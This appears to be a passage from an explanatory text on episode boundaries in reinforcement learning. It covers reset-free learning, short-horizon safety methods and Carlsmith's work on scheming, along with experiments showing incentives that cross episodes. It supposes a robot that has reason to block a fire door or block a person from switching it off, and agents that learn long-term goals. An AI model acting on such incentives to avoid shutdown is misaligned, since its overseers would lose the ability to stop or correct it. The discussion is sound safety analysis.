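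Sharma and colleagues had measured the problem some years earlier in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*. They took an algorithm that worked well with a reset every 1,000 steps and increased the gap between resets to as many as 200,000. A simulated cheetah got much worse at running, although running on an endless plain shouldn't depend on resets. They suspected that the cause was the long chain of estimates, each relying on the next, so they broke the chain by leaving out the estimated future value on every thousandth step. Training programs make the same error at time limits, but here it stabilised learning and the cheetah recovered. A fish that had to swim to a target did not recover, because it had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again.

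The EARL benchmark contains six robot tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Ordinary training often led an agent to sit at its goal and collect reward there. This is the opposite of goal avoidance, but just as bad for practice. Some methods train a second policy to bring the robot or object back to the start. With this approach, an arm learned to close a door as reliably as with frequent resets. When the task was inserting a peg, the arm always succeeded with frequent resets, but the best method without them succeeded 2% of the time.

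Agents that managed to learn without frequent resets performed better in new situations. In a mug-moving task, Sharma and colleagues tested trained policies from unfamiliar starting positions. Performance fell by 37% for the policy trained with frequent resets, and by 2% and 14% for two policies trained without them.

The gap has since narrowed. The method in *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) matched or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and peg tasks. But as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out, EARL includes occasional outside resets, so it doesn't show how agents would learn without any.

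Designers have little reason to give up resets when they are available. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, returned agents to the start at random moments and left those moves out of the value updates, so a reset neither counted as the end of an episode nor carried a penalty. On a large grid, moderately frequent resets sped up learning. The agents completed more trips and took more direct routes, so information about the goal spread back to the start faster. When resets came too often, the agents rarely reached the goal.

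Zhou and colleagues also compared resets with discounting in a grid where wind could blow the agent off a cliff. Lowering γ changed the best route, while resets sped up learning without changing it. Resets help more when the goal is hard to find. They helped in a mountain car task with an unusually deep valley and a reward only at the top, but made little difference when each step carried a penalty, and none when the valley had its normal depth. To remove goal avoidance, a designer can therefore keep counting reward after success and still return the robot to its start.

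### What a short episode keeps the agent from pursuing

Setting the value after an ending to zero makes some agents avoid their goals, but it also limits what training rewards. Suppose the charging robot can push a box out of the corridor, so that it loses 2 points now but loses 1 point fewer on every later trip. Pushing the box only lowers its return in the episodic task, but the robot has a reason to push it in the continuing task, where later trips count. That is useful if the box is in the way, but the robot would have the same reason to wedge open a fire door or block the room from which a person comes to switch it off.

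Some safety researchers therefore propose short horizons as a protection. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimises an agent only over a short span, so that it has no incentive to make many-step plans for getting reward in ways the designer didn't intend. Lengthening the span usually improves performance but also allows more of these plans. The protection is incomplete because an action that earns reward within the short span may happen to set up a longer plan, and the agent then has to look only a short way ahead to finish it.

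This protection works only if training stops rewarding the agent at the point the designer intends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The **intuitive episode** is the unit that a designer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The **incentivized episode** is the span of time over which training actually pressures the agent to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, that span can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the updates. It may be much shorter, but a designer can't limit it to one conversation just by calling each conversation an episode.

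Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give the points away, then training is rewarding results beyond that day. As Carlsmith understands it, training also encourages a language model to do work at one token that helps it predict later ones, even though the prediction of a single token would be a natural choice of episode.

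### Incentives that cross episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested such a case. Their agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by half a point but lowers the next step's by a whole point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set γ to 0, which should make each step its own episode, so the agent should defect. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means training has rewarded an effect on the future.

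A simple policy-gradient method passed the test by defecting. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many of the agents learned to cooperate instead. This common technique trains many agents in parallel, regularly compares their scores, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent's own updates still did not account for future rewards, but an agent that had cooperated on the step before a comparison tended to score higher and get copied. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

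Q-learning could fail without any such selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −0.5. Its estimates therefore did not separate the effect of the current move from that of the previous one. Setting the discount factor to zero was not enough to make the agent optimize only its immediate reward.

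Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the agents between copies of the game after every step, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, though in the worst setting agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations. There, population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests more, which can make clicks easier to predict.

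These agents are very simple, and the first game was built to make the incentive easy to find. Carlsmith also thinks selection between whole agents may exert much weaker pressure than the updates within each one. But the experiments show that a designer can't determine the rewarded span from the discount factor or the episode boundaries alone, because it depends on the entire training process, including how the designer chooses which agents to keep.

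Carlsmith adds that even a short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee short-term goals. It removes direct pressure towards long-term plans, but an agent trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because both goals may earn the same reward in training.

This drawback of the conversion hardly matters for a robot in a sealed simulation, because the reset undoes the robot's changes. It matters more when the agent's actions have effects that survive a reset, particularly on people. The designer can then give success a fixed value, as in the earlier remedy, instead of letting the algorithm learn its value from later trips. If docking is always worth as much as waiting forever, the robot loses nothing by finishing, and it benefits from the box, the fire door or the blocked room only if they help it on the current trip.
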